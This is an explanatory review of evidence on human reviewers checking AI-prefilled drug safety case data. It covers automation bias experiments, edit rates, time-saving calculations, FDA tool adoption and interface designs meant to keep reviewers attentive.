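Researchers who build collections of medical text often have software highlight the relevant words and then have people correct the highlights. This is similar to a case-processing screen that highlights possible side effects in the source document.

People do remove wrong highlights. In *MedLexSp*, a project on Spanish medical language, software marked 56,343 terms in 1,200 texts, and human reviewers reduced the number by 17%, to 46,699. Some of the removed marks were wrong because the word had a different meaning in context. For example, *vacuna* can mean "vaccine" or "he vaccinates". Others were duplicates, such as "pain" marked separately inside "headache". The count does not show how many wrong marks the reviewers left in place.

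Adding what the software missed can be the larger part of the work. *PGxCorpus, a manually annotated corpus for pharmacogenomics* covers texts on how genes affect people's response to drugs. About 94% of the software's marks pointed to something that belonged in the final version, even if the exact boundaries or category needed correction. But the software had found only 64% of what was in the final version. People added the other 36%, which a reviewer who checked only the existing marks would have left out.

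These people clearly read beyond the highlights, but how much they overlooked is unknown because the final version served as the reference standard. A term that neither the software nor the people noticed does not count as a miss in the 64%.

Pre-marking can save time. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports that using software to mark names and other identifying details in pathology reports for people to remove made the work faster, with little difference in quality. The paper also warns that a different tool could lower quality and that adapting the software takes time. Names and addresses are also easier to recognise than side effects, since a reader can usually tell that a phrase like "Mrs Martin" is a name.

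### Values and labels from language models

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a close equivalent of a pre-filled field. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table had a figure above it for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, described as coming from an AI, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and based the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in earlier work.

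| Error in the pre-filled figure | Share of checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| Typing mistake, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Real figure from the table, but for the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The workers could find a swapped digit by comparing two numbers, but to find the errors they usually missed, they had to understand a rule. In another table, a correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of the workers accepted it, so most would have made a false correction.

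In the case of the man who felt faint, a misspelled drug name would resemble the swapped digits, and the start date of a different drug would resemble the figure from the wrong year. Whether "felt faint" belongs under "dizziness" and whether the case is "non-serious" both depend on rules. Trained reviewers know that a hospital admission makes a case serious, so they should judge seriousness much better than online workers who had just read the instructions. Their advantage is probably smaller for coding conventions, which are more numerous and less clear-cut.

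The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without a suggestion, so the 31% does not show how much harm the pre-filled figures did. People who cannot apply a rule when checking an answer may also fail to apply it when finding one. More than half of the figures used to measure performance were wrong, a far higher share than in most drug safety software, and rarer errors might be harder to notice.

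Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the workers had to type the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the other half only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. In drug safety this trade-off would be harmful, because rejecting "non-serious" can mean more work for the reviewer, and a missed serious case does more harm than a false alarm.

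Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start did no better or worse afterwards than those who saw three right ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference either. Workers who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so this result only weakly supports choosing sceptical reviewers.

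Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task where the answer, unlike a greenhouse gas figure, is partly a matter of opinion. They recruited 410 online workers, most of whom labelled excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid vaccination with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some worked unaided, some saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text, and some saw them already highlighted among the answer options.

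Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. Those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Workers with suggestions felt more confident but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without suggestions. However, they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

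GPT-4's suggestions changed the results, though not necessarily for the worse, since its labels may sometimes have been better than the workers' own. The label for people who based their vaccination decision on data applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts when workers were unaided and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. An analyst comparing the two sets would see a nearly fivefold increase, although the conversations were the same. If a new coding tool had a similar effect on "dizziness", the number of dizziness cases could jump in the month the company installed it, with no change in the drug or the patients.

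The suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that judges its software by the codes its reviewers have approved risks overestimating the software's performance in the same way.

Evidence from experts is more reassuring. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists corrected a language model's drafts of structured data from cancer reports. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.844 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then redid 196 cases without the drafts. Agreement did not change in 72 of 93 comparisons, and the average change was tiny. It should have fallen if the drafts had been leading both pathologists to the same answers.

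The test is reasonable but indirect, because two people can agree on a wrong answer. The pathologists may also have remembered some of the cases from the first round. Still, pathology reports contain many definite facts, such as the organ a tumour came from, and specialists know what to look for. Seriousness and dates in a safety case are more like those facts than like the themes in a conversation about vaccines. Deciding whether the tablet caused the fall takes judgement, so the results of Schroeder and colleagues are a more relevant warning for that task.

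### When pre-filling leaves fewer errors

People who fill in blank forms also make mistakes, such as swapping digits, skipping lines and coding the same words differently on different days. A fair evaluation of pre-filling therefore subtracts the human errors it prevents from the machine errors that reviewers miss.

Let m be the share of entries that people get wrong on a blank form, after any checks they already do. As before, e is the software's error rate, d is the reviewers' detection rate, and f is their false-correction rate. Pre-filling leaves fewer errors when

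e·(1−d) + (1−e)·f < m

The next table uses invented numbers, with f at 0.5% throughout.

| Field | Wrong on a blank form (m) | Wrong in the software's output (e) | Detection rate (d) | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug start date | 3% | 1% | 80% | 0.7% |
| Event code | 15% | 12% | 31% | 8.7% |
| Seriousness | 1% | 4% | 70% | 1.7% |

Pre-filling the event code reduces errors even though reviewers miss most of the software's mistakes, because the software is more accurate than people working from a blank form. In general, if the software is at least as accurate as people with a blank form, pre-filling lowers the error rate as long as reviewers correct more entries than they spoil. Seriousness is different in this example because people rarely get it wrong on their own. Reviewers would have to catch more than 87% of the software's errors for pre-filling to lower the error rate.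 Missing a serious case is also the more harmful mistake, so seriousness is a good candidate for leaving blank until a person has read the source.

The same reasoning applies to events missing from the list. Suppose people reading without help find 90% of events, and the software lists 64%, the share that the pre-marking software found in *PGxCorpus*. Reviewers who keep all the correct entries must then find at least 72% of the missing events to match their unaided performance. If the software lists 95%, they beat that performance even if they never look for a missing event. Even with this higher average, they might miss unusual events that a person reading the whole source would have noticed, because such events could make up most of the missing 5%.

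Consistency is an advantage of software, but it also makes errors repeat. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, which found that errors left after pre-marking were more systematic than those in purely human work. If the software wrongly codes every "felt faint" as "dizziness", the company can find and correct all the cases with one search once somebody notices. Until then, the error can hide a signal, as with the miscoded optic nerve cases. Inconsistent human coders would probably have put a few under the right term, which might have been enough to make someone look further.

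## Studies inside drug safety organisations: acceptance, time saved and new work

Those experiments tested students, hospital coders and online workers rather than people who process safety cases for a living. More direct evidence has to come from drug companies and regulators that have tried such software on their own staff, but there is little of it. CIOMS describes the field's experience of testing people and AI together as limited. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from August 2026, counts four core empirical studies of language models used for literature screening, document retrieval and similar support in drug safety.

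Testing a person and a program together is harder than testing the program alone. CIOMS points out that people differ in skill and preferences, so a result from one reviewer may not hold for another. It also says that the people in the test should have the same qualifications as the eventual users. The answer key can also be incomplete. If experts working alone supply the correct answers, and a reviewer using the software finds a side effect they overlooked, the discovery counts as an error.

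Most of the evidence is about speed and acceptance. It is fairly good on whether software can shorten some tasks and why reviewers welcome some tools and refuse others, but very limited on how many machine errors reviewers catch.

### Time saved on letters and data entry

Bayer's French drug safety department tried a language model for drafting letters that ask reporters for missing details, such as a patient's kidney function before treatment. Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues timed the work on 122 cases (*Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, 2025). An evaluator in Bayer's global team read each case and listed questions in English. The tool translated them into French and put them into a standard letter for a patient or a health professional. A drug safety officer then checked the draft and changed it if necessary.

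Three officers worked without the tool for nine weeks and then with it for nine weeks. The average time per case fell from 22.25 minutes to 16.97, including the time spent checking the draft, sending the letter and updating the database. After adjustment for the officer, the type of recipient and the number of questions, the saving was 23.3% (95% confidence interval 13.8% to 32.8%). At Bayer France's recent volumes, this saving amounts to 8 to 14 working days a year for the whole department.

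All three officers worked without the tool first, although the title calls this a cross-over study, in which participants would normally try the two methods in different orders. One officer was a newcomer who would probably have become faster anyway. The adjustment allowed for differences in speed between officers, but not for an officer improving over time. The officers also handled 74 cases in the second period, up from 48 in the first, and the heavier load may have made them hurry. Choosing at random, case by case, whether the officer used the tool would have been a stronger design. The tool probably saved time, since the gap was more than five minutes on a 22-minute task, but the exact size of the saving is uncertain.

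The evidence on quality is much weaker. Benaïche and colleagues did not assess the drafts, because Bayer's procedure required an officer to check every letter before sending it. This assumes that officers check carefully, which experiments on automation bias call into question. Instead, they measured effectiveness by the reply rate, which was 36% for letters written with the tool and 42% for letters written without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few letters the data are compatible with anything from 23 percentage points fewer replies with the tool to 13 points more.

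A reply rate would also miss some important errors. If the draft left out the question about kidney function, the nurse might answer promptly, but the case would still lack that information. Benaïche and colleagues cite an experiment outside health care, by Noy and Zhang, in which ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. A similar quality score for the Bayer letters would have shown whether officers were sending equally good letters sooner.

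The GPT-4 extraction trial that CIOMS describes tested data entry, a more central part of case processing. It came after simpler extraction software had failed to improve case intake consistently under real conditions. The company randomly assigned four experienced professionals either to enter all the data by hand or to start from fields that GPT-4 had filled in, and recorded how long they spent on each source document.

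Random assignment is an advantage over the Bayer study, but four people are very few. Suppose their usual times per document are 18, 20, 22 and 28 minutes, and two are assigned to work with the software and two without it. The two fastest have a one in six chance of both getting the software. They would then average 19 minutes against 25 for the others, so the software would appear to save 24% of the time even if it had no effect. Having each person work both with and without the software, on different documents and in random order, would remove most of this problem.

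Companies' adoption of AI is poor evidence that it saves them time. Benaïche and colleagues cite surveys of companies in TransCelerate, an industry group. In these surveys, the share of companies using AI to follow up on cases rose from 19% in 2020 to 35% in 2021, but the surveys did not report whether those using AI had become more efficient.

### Software and people reading the same literature

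Companies also have to search medical journals for reports of side effects. *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2024) tested a model at AstraZeneca that picks out articles for review, while human teams did the same job in parallel. The main measure was recall, the share of relevant articles found, because the biggest risk was missing a safety signal. The model's recall was comparable to the teams'.

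AstraZeneca accepted the model only for products where the test had rigorously shown it to be non-inferior, which normally means that any shortfall is smaller than a limit set in advance. This restriction is sensible because an average over all products could hide poor results for one of them. It is also easier to meet for products with a large literature. Gathering enough evidence for a new drug with ten relevant articles a year would take a long time, so people would probably have to keep reading the articles on the least familiar drugs.

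CIOMS cites this study when it recommends testing whether people and software together do better than people alone. The comparison with parallel teams tested something narrower, whether a model could do a first sort about as well as people can. The results are good evidence that it can, although all the researchers worked for AstraZeneca, which also paid for the study. Because the teams did not work from the model's output, the comparison provides no evidence about automation bias.

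A model with the same recall as human reviewers does not necessarily reduce work either. Suppose a team spends one minute on each of 1,000 abstracts and selects 90 articles for full reading, including 45 of the 50 relevant ones. A model also finds 45 but selects 200 articles. The company saves 1,000 minutes of sorting, but if a full reading takes ten minutes, the 110 extra articles take 1,100 minutes. The work also moves from the people who sort abstracts to those who assess articles.

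### Why FDA reviewers took up one tool and not another

FDA reviewers work with cases at a later stage. They assemble the reports about a particular drug and event, remove duplicates, and judge for each report whether the drug likely caused the event. The agency developed one tool to remove duplicates and another to judge causality. Reviewers accepted the first but not the second. Ball, Talal and colleagues (2024) try to explain why in *Trust but Verify*.

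Reviewers had been finding duplicates by comparing reports in spreadsheets, first the coded fields and then the narratives. The new tool compared many of the same details and showed which ones made two reports look alike. All reviewers could try it on their own work for six months. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it and had medium to high confidence in its output.

The reviewers disagreed on whether the tool saved time. One called it "a big help to save time". Another doubted that it had saved any on that set of reports, but said it had found duplicates they would have missed. Several used it as a second check after their own search. Reviewers who work this way may spend more time in total but produce a set of reports with fewer duplicates. A study that measured only working time would show a loss despite this benefit.

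The causality tool estimated how likely the drug was to have caused the event. The FDA suggested that reviewers could use the estimates to decide which reports to read first. But they would still have had to assess every report, and sorting them by priority was not part of their procedure. Another option was to use only a label for whether a report contained enough information to assess. Reviewers feared that a wrong label could make them miss an important report, and asked to see how the algorithm worked. They also distrusted it because it relied on some features that they did not use, and did not take into account outside knowledge they drew on, such as what is known about the patient's other medicines.

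Ball and colleagues explain these reactions with Diffusion of Innovations, a theory of why people adopt new technology. They suggest that reviewers accepted the duplicate tool because it had a visible advantage, could be tried without commitment, and resembled the way they already worked. This is plausible, but the researchers applied the theory after they knew which tool had succeeded, and comparing two tools cannot show which of these features mattered most. The tools also differed in other ways. Reviewers thought the causality algorithm was not accurate enough, and a mistake about causality has worse consequences than a mistake about a duplicate.

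Reviewers hesitated to use the software even though they had helped to set its requirements and test its screens. Showing them more of the algorithm's reasoning might not have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of clinical decision software which found that explanations added after the fact often increase users' mental effort and may not match how experts reason.

The refusal could be a case of undue distrust, but reviewers had reason to think the task was hard. The 61% agreement mentioned earlier was among three human experts who rated the reports in the FDA study that supplied the training data. Three people guessing between two equally common answers would all agree 25% of the time.

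The later pilot by Wu and colleagues gives the sceptics some support, because a language model too readily classified ambiguous cases as assessable. The evidence is weak, since the findings are preliminary and were published without figures. Experts often disagree with one another, so some of the differences between the model's classifications and theirs may be ordinary disagreement. But ordinary disagreement should go in both directions, and the model tended to accept cases that people would reject.

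The reviewers in the earlier project had feared the opposite. A filter that accepts too many reports does not lose any, but it wastes time if a reviewer then reads the extra ones and concludes that they cannot be judged. If nobody reads the accepted reports again, those with too little information enter the analysis as if they were sound evidence.

### What an edit rate can mean

Case-processing software can log every change a reviewer makes, so a company may know its edit rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change, even if it has never run an experiment. For yes-or-no decisions and suggested codes, people often call this the override rate. In the GPT-4 extraction trial, the edit rate was about 3.5%, or 2.4 corrections per case.

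A low rate is good news only if reviewers are paying attention. With e as the share of outputs that are wrong, d as the detection rate and f as the false-correction rate,

edit rate = e·d + (1−e)·f

The log records the total but none of the three numbers that determine it. The table shows how many errors the software must have made at different detection rates, given those 2.4 corrections and assuming none of them were false.

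| Detection rate | Machine errors per case | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

A manager who looked only at the log could not tell these situations apart, because in daily use there is no answer key.

Trends in the edit rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose the software gets 4% of fields wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, for an edit rate of 3.6%. A year later the rate is 1.8%. The software may have improved so that only 2% of fields are wrong, with reviewers still catching 90% of the errors, which leaves 0.2% of fields wrong after review. Or the software may be unchanged while reviewers now catch only 45% of its errors, which leaves 2.2% wrong. The second case leaves eleven times as many errors, but a company might reduce review in either case.

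Edit rates may also be high because the software is poor, or because reviewers distrust it and change correct entries. In narratives, many edits are matters of taste, such as replacing "the woman" with "the patient". A company therefore learns more by counting changes by field and by consequence. Ten changes from "non-serious" to "serious" matter more than several hundred rewordings. Screen design also affects the count. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, online workers made fewer corrections when rejecting a figure meant typing a new one.

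Comparing reviewers can help if the company distributes cases at random, as Bayer did among its three officers, because each reviewer should then receive about the same share of machine errors. If one changes 4% of fields and another changes 1%, either the second is missing errors or the first is changing correct entries, and a colleague can read a sample of both reviewers' cases to find out. Review times can also help. Someone who approves seventy fields in forty seconds without opening the source has not checked them, but a ten-minute review isn't proof of careful checking, since the reviewer may have been interrupted. Estimating how many errors reviewers missed still requires an independent check of the cases they reviewed.

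### When checking is quicker than typing

Software saves a reviewer time only if

checking time + error rate × repair time < manual entry time

For a whole case, the error rate becomes the average number of errors the reviewer has to correct. The times in this table are invented.

| Minutes per case | One-page email | Twelve-page hospital letter |
|---|---|---|
| Manual entry | 20 | 50 |
| Checking the pre-filled fields against the source | 8 | 35 |
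| Repairs | 4 (2 errors, 2 minutes each) | 24 (8 errors, 3 minutes each) |
| Total with software | 12 | 59 |
| Time saved | 8 | −9 |

If 80% of the cases are emails and 20% are hospital letters, the software cuts the average time from 26 minutes to 21.4, a saving of 18%. If half are hospital letters, the average rises from 35 minutes to 35.5. The software stops saving time when hospital letters make up about 47% of the cases. A company that tested it on emails and then launched a drug used mainly in hospitals could therefore lose the whole saving, even if the software stayed the same. Such a company would do better to use the software only for emails, which would cut the average from 35 minutes to 31 if half the cases were hospital letters.

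Long documents do not always reduce the saving. In the Scandinavian coding trial described earlier, suggested codes seemed to help with long discharge summaries but not with short ones. At Bayer, cases took from 9 to 38 minutes without the tool and from 10 to 25 minutes with it, so any gain came on the slower letters. Translating and adapting many questions takes a long time, but reading a finished draft may not. The saving depends on whether checking time grows as fast as manual time when the work gets harder. For extraction, checking time may well grow as fast, because the reviewer has to read all twelve pages to find an event that the software left out.

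The inequality also fits the FDA's experience. Reviewers could verify a proposed pair of duplicates fairly easily, but to check a causality judgement they had to assess the report again. That takes as long as doing the work without the tool, so even a very accurate tool saves no time unless people stop checking its output.

Careless review looks efficient by this measure. A reviewer who skims the one-page email in three minutes and corrects one of its two errors finishes in five minutes. That saves 15 minutes, compared with 8 for a colleague who checks properly. If the company judges reviewers or software by time alone, it will rate the careless reviewer higher, and whoever finds the remaining error later will have to deal with it. A fair comparison of working times has to hold accuracy constant, or at least report it.

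The same applies to advertised savings. A vendor that counts only typing could claim an 80% reduction for the email, from 20 minutes of data entry to 4 minutes of correction, although the whole job became only 40% shorter. Such figures are unverified until a company has timed the complete task on its own mix of cases. Regulators' figures also need careful reading. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 FDA paper for the statement that duplicate detection can reduce manual work by up to 60%, which is the best result rather than the usual one.

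### Where the work goes

Some of the time saved is spent on other tasks on the same case. If the software flags seven of seventy fields as doubtful and each flag takes half a minute to resolve on top of the normal check, that adds 3.5 minutes per case. In the example with 80% emails, this would use up about three-quarters of the saving.

Once a company lets software handle simple emails alone, reviewers see mostly hospital letters. Total work may fall while the average time per reviewed case rises from about 21 minutes to 59. If a manager keeps the old daily quota, reviewers will have to check the hardest cases at the speed they used for easy ones.

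Some of the new work is separate from processing individual cases. CIOMS expects drug safety staff to spend more time testing software, monitoring its results, resolving inconsistent assessments and dealing with vendors. Quality assurance staff will have to learn to judge whether human oversight is adequate. The AstraZeneca test is an example of this extra work, because human teams had to keep sorting articles while the model sorted them too.

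Test sets take a lot of work to build and do not last. CIOMS advises companies to write explicit instructions for the people who label the cases, and often to have several people label the same ones. If two people each label 500 cases at 20 minutes per case, the work takes 333 hours, which equals the time saved by pre-filling about 4,300 cases at 4.6 minutes each. A company with 6,000 cases a month recovers those hours in about three weeks. One with 300 cases a month needs more than a year, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Even with the same software and cases, pre-filling can therefore save time at a large company but take more time than it saves at a small one.

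Labelling only the items that the model picks out in a random sample takes less work and shows how many of those picks are correct. But CIOMS notes that such a set is specific to one version of the model, so people have to redo or extend it when the model changes, and that it cannot show what the model missed. New regulations, revised medical dictionaries or a move from medicines to vaccines can also require changes to the software.

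Someone also has to write and update the instructions that a language model works from. The 2026 review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* describes a test by Painter and colleagues in which GPT-4 turned drug safety questions into database queries. It got 8.3% of the queries right alone and 78.3% when given a document explaining the company's data. That document goes out of date when the database changes. Even with it, more than one query in five was wrong, and a wrong query can return a normal-looking table, so a person who understands both the question and the database still has to check the queries.

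Companies also need to record which entries came from software. CIOMS warns of a vicious circle in which machine-generated information becomes part of the reference standard for the next model. If a reviewer fails to correct the "non-serious" label in the nurse's case, that label could enter a later training set as a correct human decision.

*Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* describes a Canadian public health programme, outside drug safety, that has built several of these tasks into its routine. Its software codes injury reports from hospitals, selects random cases for manual checking, and flags low-confidence ones for review and retraining. It also flags cases coded with high confidence, so that the programme can show hospital staff examples of clearly written reports. A drug company could also improve the reports it receives by adding the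 question "Did the patient stay overnight?" to its reporting form, which would have prevented the confusion over "still on the ward". Better reports help human readers as well as software, but someone has to find the recurring problems and persuade reporters to change what they write.

The new work often falls to better-paid staff. Saving 4.6 minutes of a data-entry clerk's time at €30 an hour is worth €2.30. If the physician who reads the case later spends two extra minutes sorting out an awkward machine-written narrative, at €100 an hour, that costs €3.33. The company then saves 2.6 minutes of staff time overall but spends €1.03 more on the case.

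### Keeping the ability to work without the software

People who stop filling in forms may become worse at it, and new staff may never learn. CIOMS forecasts a smaller, less experienced workforce and compares this to what happens when companies move work abroad. It also expects experts to have more time for scientifically complex work, which could improve their judgement on difficult cases while they become slower at routine ones.

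Benaïche and colleagues report that the tool saved more time for inexperienced staff, who also have the most to learn from doing the work themselves. Writing many letters from scratch teaches officers which missing facts make a case impossible to assess, so an officer who has only approved drafts may not notice when a draft leaves out a necessary question. The study followed officers using the tool for nine weeks, which is too short to show whether this happens.

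Reviewers need to be skilled at manual entry so that they can check the software's work and take over when it fails. CIOMS advises including AI in the business continuity plan for critical drug safety processes, so that the company can still meet its legal duties during a failure. Suppose a company receives 300 cases a day and has just enough staff to process them at 21.4 minutes each with the software. If the software fails and practised staff need 26 minutes per case, the backlog grows by 23 hours of work a day. If staff are out of practice and need 35 minutes, it grows by 68 hours a day, and the 15-day deadlines still apply.

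The company could keep people in practice by giving them a blank form for one case in twenty. On the same figures, those 15 cases a day would take about 70 minutes longer in total than with the software.

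## Experiments on ways to keep reviewers checking

Drug companies can try to keep reviewers attentive by changing the screen, the training or how they organise the work. Researchers have tested some of these changes on online workers, students, trainee teachers and doctors. None of the experiments described here involved drug safety reviewers.

### Answering before the suggestion appears

In independent-first review, the reviewer reads the nurse's email with the seriousness field blank, enters "serious", and only then sees the software's classification, "non-serious". This is a cognitive forcing step, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think about the task themselves.

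*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to keep people checking an AI's suggestions, using 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

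| Arrangement | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people given wrong advice still did well below the 49% they managed without AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the steps made people less accurate when the advice was right. Based on the averages, people given right advice found the ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and 67% with a forcing step, a difference that could be due to chance.

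In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) isolated the effect of answering before seeing AI advice. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios, half of which came with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, those who answered first gave the experts' answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Those who answered first copied the misleading advice in full in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the other group.

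With good advice, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with answering first lowering scores by roughly 12 percentage points. People may become attached to their first answer and reject a good correction.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results. In the first experiment, 150 people judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, with an AI assessment that was wrong in one case out of three. Some gave an answer before seeing the assessment, and the others saw it at the start. In the case with the wrong assessment, 66% of those who answered first were right before they saw it, but only 43% were right afterwards. Among those who saw it at the start, 34% were right, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.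 In a second experiment, 260 people each saw three wrong assessments, and 31.3% of those who answered first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Few people in the first experiment adopted the AI's verdict. Of the 74 who gave their own answer first, 10 switched to the AI's verdict and 32 moved to a "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as wrong. A seriousness field has no middle option, so it is hard to predict how those 32 would have filled it in. But the dermatologists described earlier also answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the software was wrong.

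*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites another negative result. In a test with 373 participants, three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI advice on whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps failed particularly among people low in "need for cognition", who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also reported that forcing steps helped such people less. In their data, these people improved about as much as others at finding the ingredient to remove, but less at finding the best replacement.

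One way to prevent reviewers from deferring to the software unnoticed is to have the system save their first answer and a colleague settle any disagreement with the software, much as a third person resolves mismatches in some double data entry. Agudo and colleagues propose a similar process in which the person decides first, the AI offers a second opinion, and someone else examines the discrepancies.

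Having reviewers answer before they see the software's suggestion would make little sense for all seventy fields, since they would be filling in the form by hand. It could also lower accuracy where the software is rarely wrong. If one suggestion in 29 is wrong, a 16-point gain on wrong suggestions adds about 0.6 points to overall accuracy, and a one-point loss on right ones subtracts almost a full point. Seriousness is a good candidate because errors there matter so much, and answering first adds only a few seconds if the reviewer was going to read the email anyway. The list of events is another, because a reviewer who writes down "kidney injury, rash" before seeing the software's list will notice if the rash is missing from it.

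### Explanations

A screen could give a reason under each suggestion, such as "Non-serious: no hospital admission reported". Reviewers often ask for this, as FDA reviewers did with the causality tool. The evidence that giving reasons helps reviewers catch errors is poor.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the AI's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

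| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Average time when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which partly explains why people agreed with wrong answers so often even without an explanation.

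For three of the questions, the explanation of the wrong answer contained a contradiction, such as a statement that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil followed by population figures that work out at about half. People accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Because there were only three such questions, their other features may account for part of the difference.

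Explanations may work better when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation such as "No hospital admission reported" is easy to check against a short email, because the reviewer can look for an admission and find "still on the ward". An explanation is less likely to help with a twelve-page letter or a causality judgement, where checking takes about as long as doing the work.

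### Links from each field to its source

Many screens let the reviewer click a field to see the passage that supports it. In the experiment on factual questions, source links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. They also added half a minute when the answer was wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a source and 24.2% of the time when they had links but did not open them. More careful people may have clicked more often, which could explain the difference.

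Those links led to outside websites that were mostly accurate. In case processing, the software picks the passage it links to, so a misreading can affect both the field and its link. *HoT* (2025) tested a more similar setup, in which language models highlighted the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that relied on them. It randomly assigned 63 students to check answers with or without the highlights.

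| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |

With highlights, students took a quarter less time but caught fewer errors. The paper argues that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in real use, where most answers are right. By these figures, that is true if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. In 1,000 fields with 40 errors, students with highlights would leave 18 errors uncorrected and reject 149 right answers, making 167 mistakes. Without highlights, they would leave 11 errors uncorrected and reject 203 right answers, making 214 mistakes.

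The advantage comes entirely from students rejecting correct answers, which trained reviewers with the source open should do far less often. If reviewers wrongly changed only 0.5% of correct fields on either screen, about 23 errors would remain with highlights and 16 without them. Highlights might still be worth using because they save time on low-risk fields.

A link also cannot lead reviewers to something the software overlooked. To catch omissions, a company could instead highlight the medical words in the email that no field has used, which would make the rash stand out. A separate program, such as a dictionary search, would have to find these words, because the extraction model has already missed the rash.

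### Showing the confidence score

A screen can colour fields with low confidence scores yellow so that the reviewer looks at them first. CIOMS lists confidence scores among its ways to reduce risk, and Wu and colleagues recommend review processes that take the model's uncertainty into account. Neither reports a test on reviewers.

Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of this. One group that saw suggestions immediately also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw only the explanation. This is weak evidence against showing confidence, since a small benefit could have gone undetected.

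Even well-calibrated scores would shift reviewers' attention without necessarily increasing it. Suppose reviewers detect 70% of errors when they see no scores. When low-scoring fields are coloured yellow, they detect 90% of the errors in those fields but relax elsewhere and detect only 50%. The colouring then helps only if more than half of all errors are in yellow fields. Hiding the high scores would not stop reviewers from relaxing, because a field without a warning looks safe. They would still pass over the seriousness field in the nurse's case, which was marked "non-serious" with a score of 0.97.

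### Training and warnings

CIOMS advises companies to train staff in how the software works internally and where its output is known to need human review. In case processing, a trainer could show reviewers twenty emails in which the software missed a hospital stay because the word "hospitalised" did not appear. This is more useful than a general lecture on automation bias, but CIOMS gives no trial results for either kind of training.

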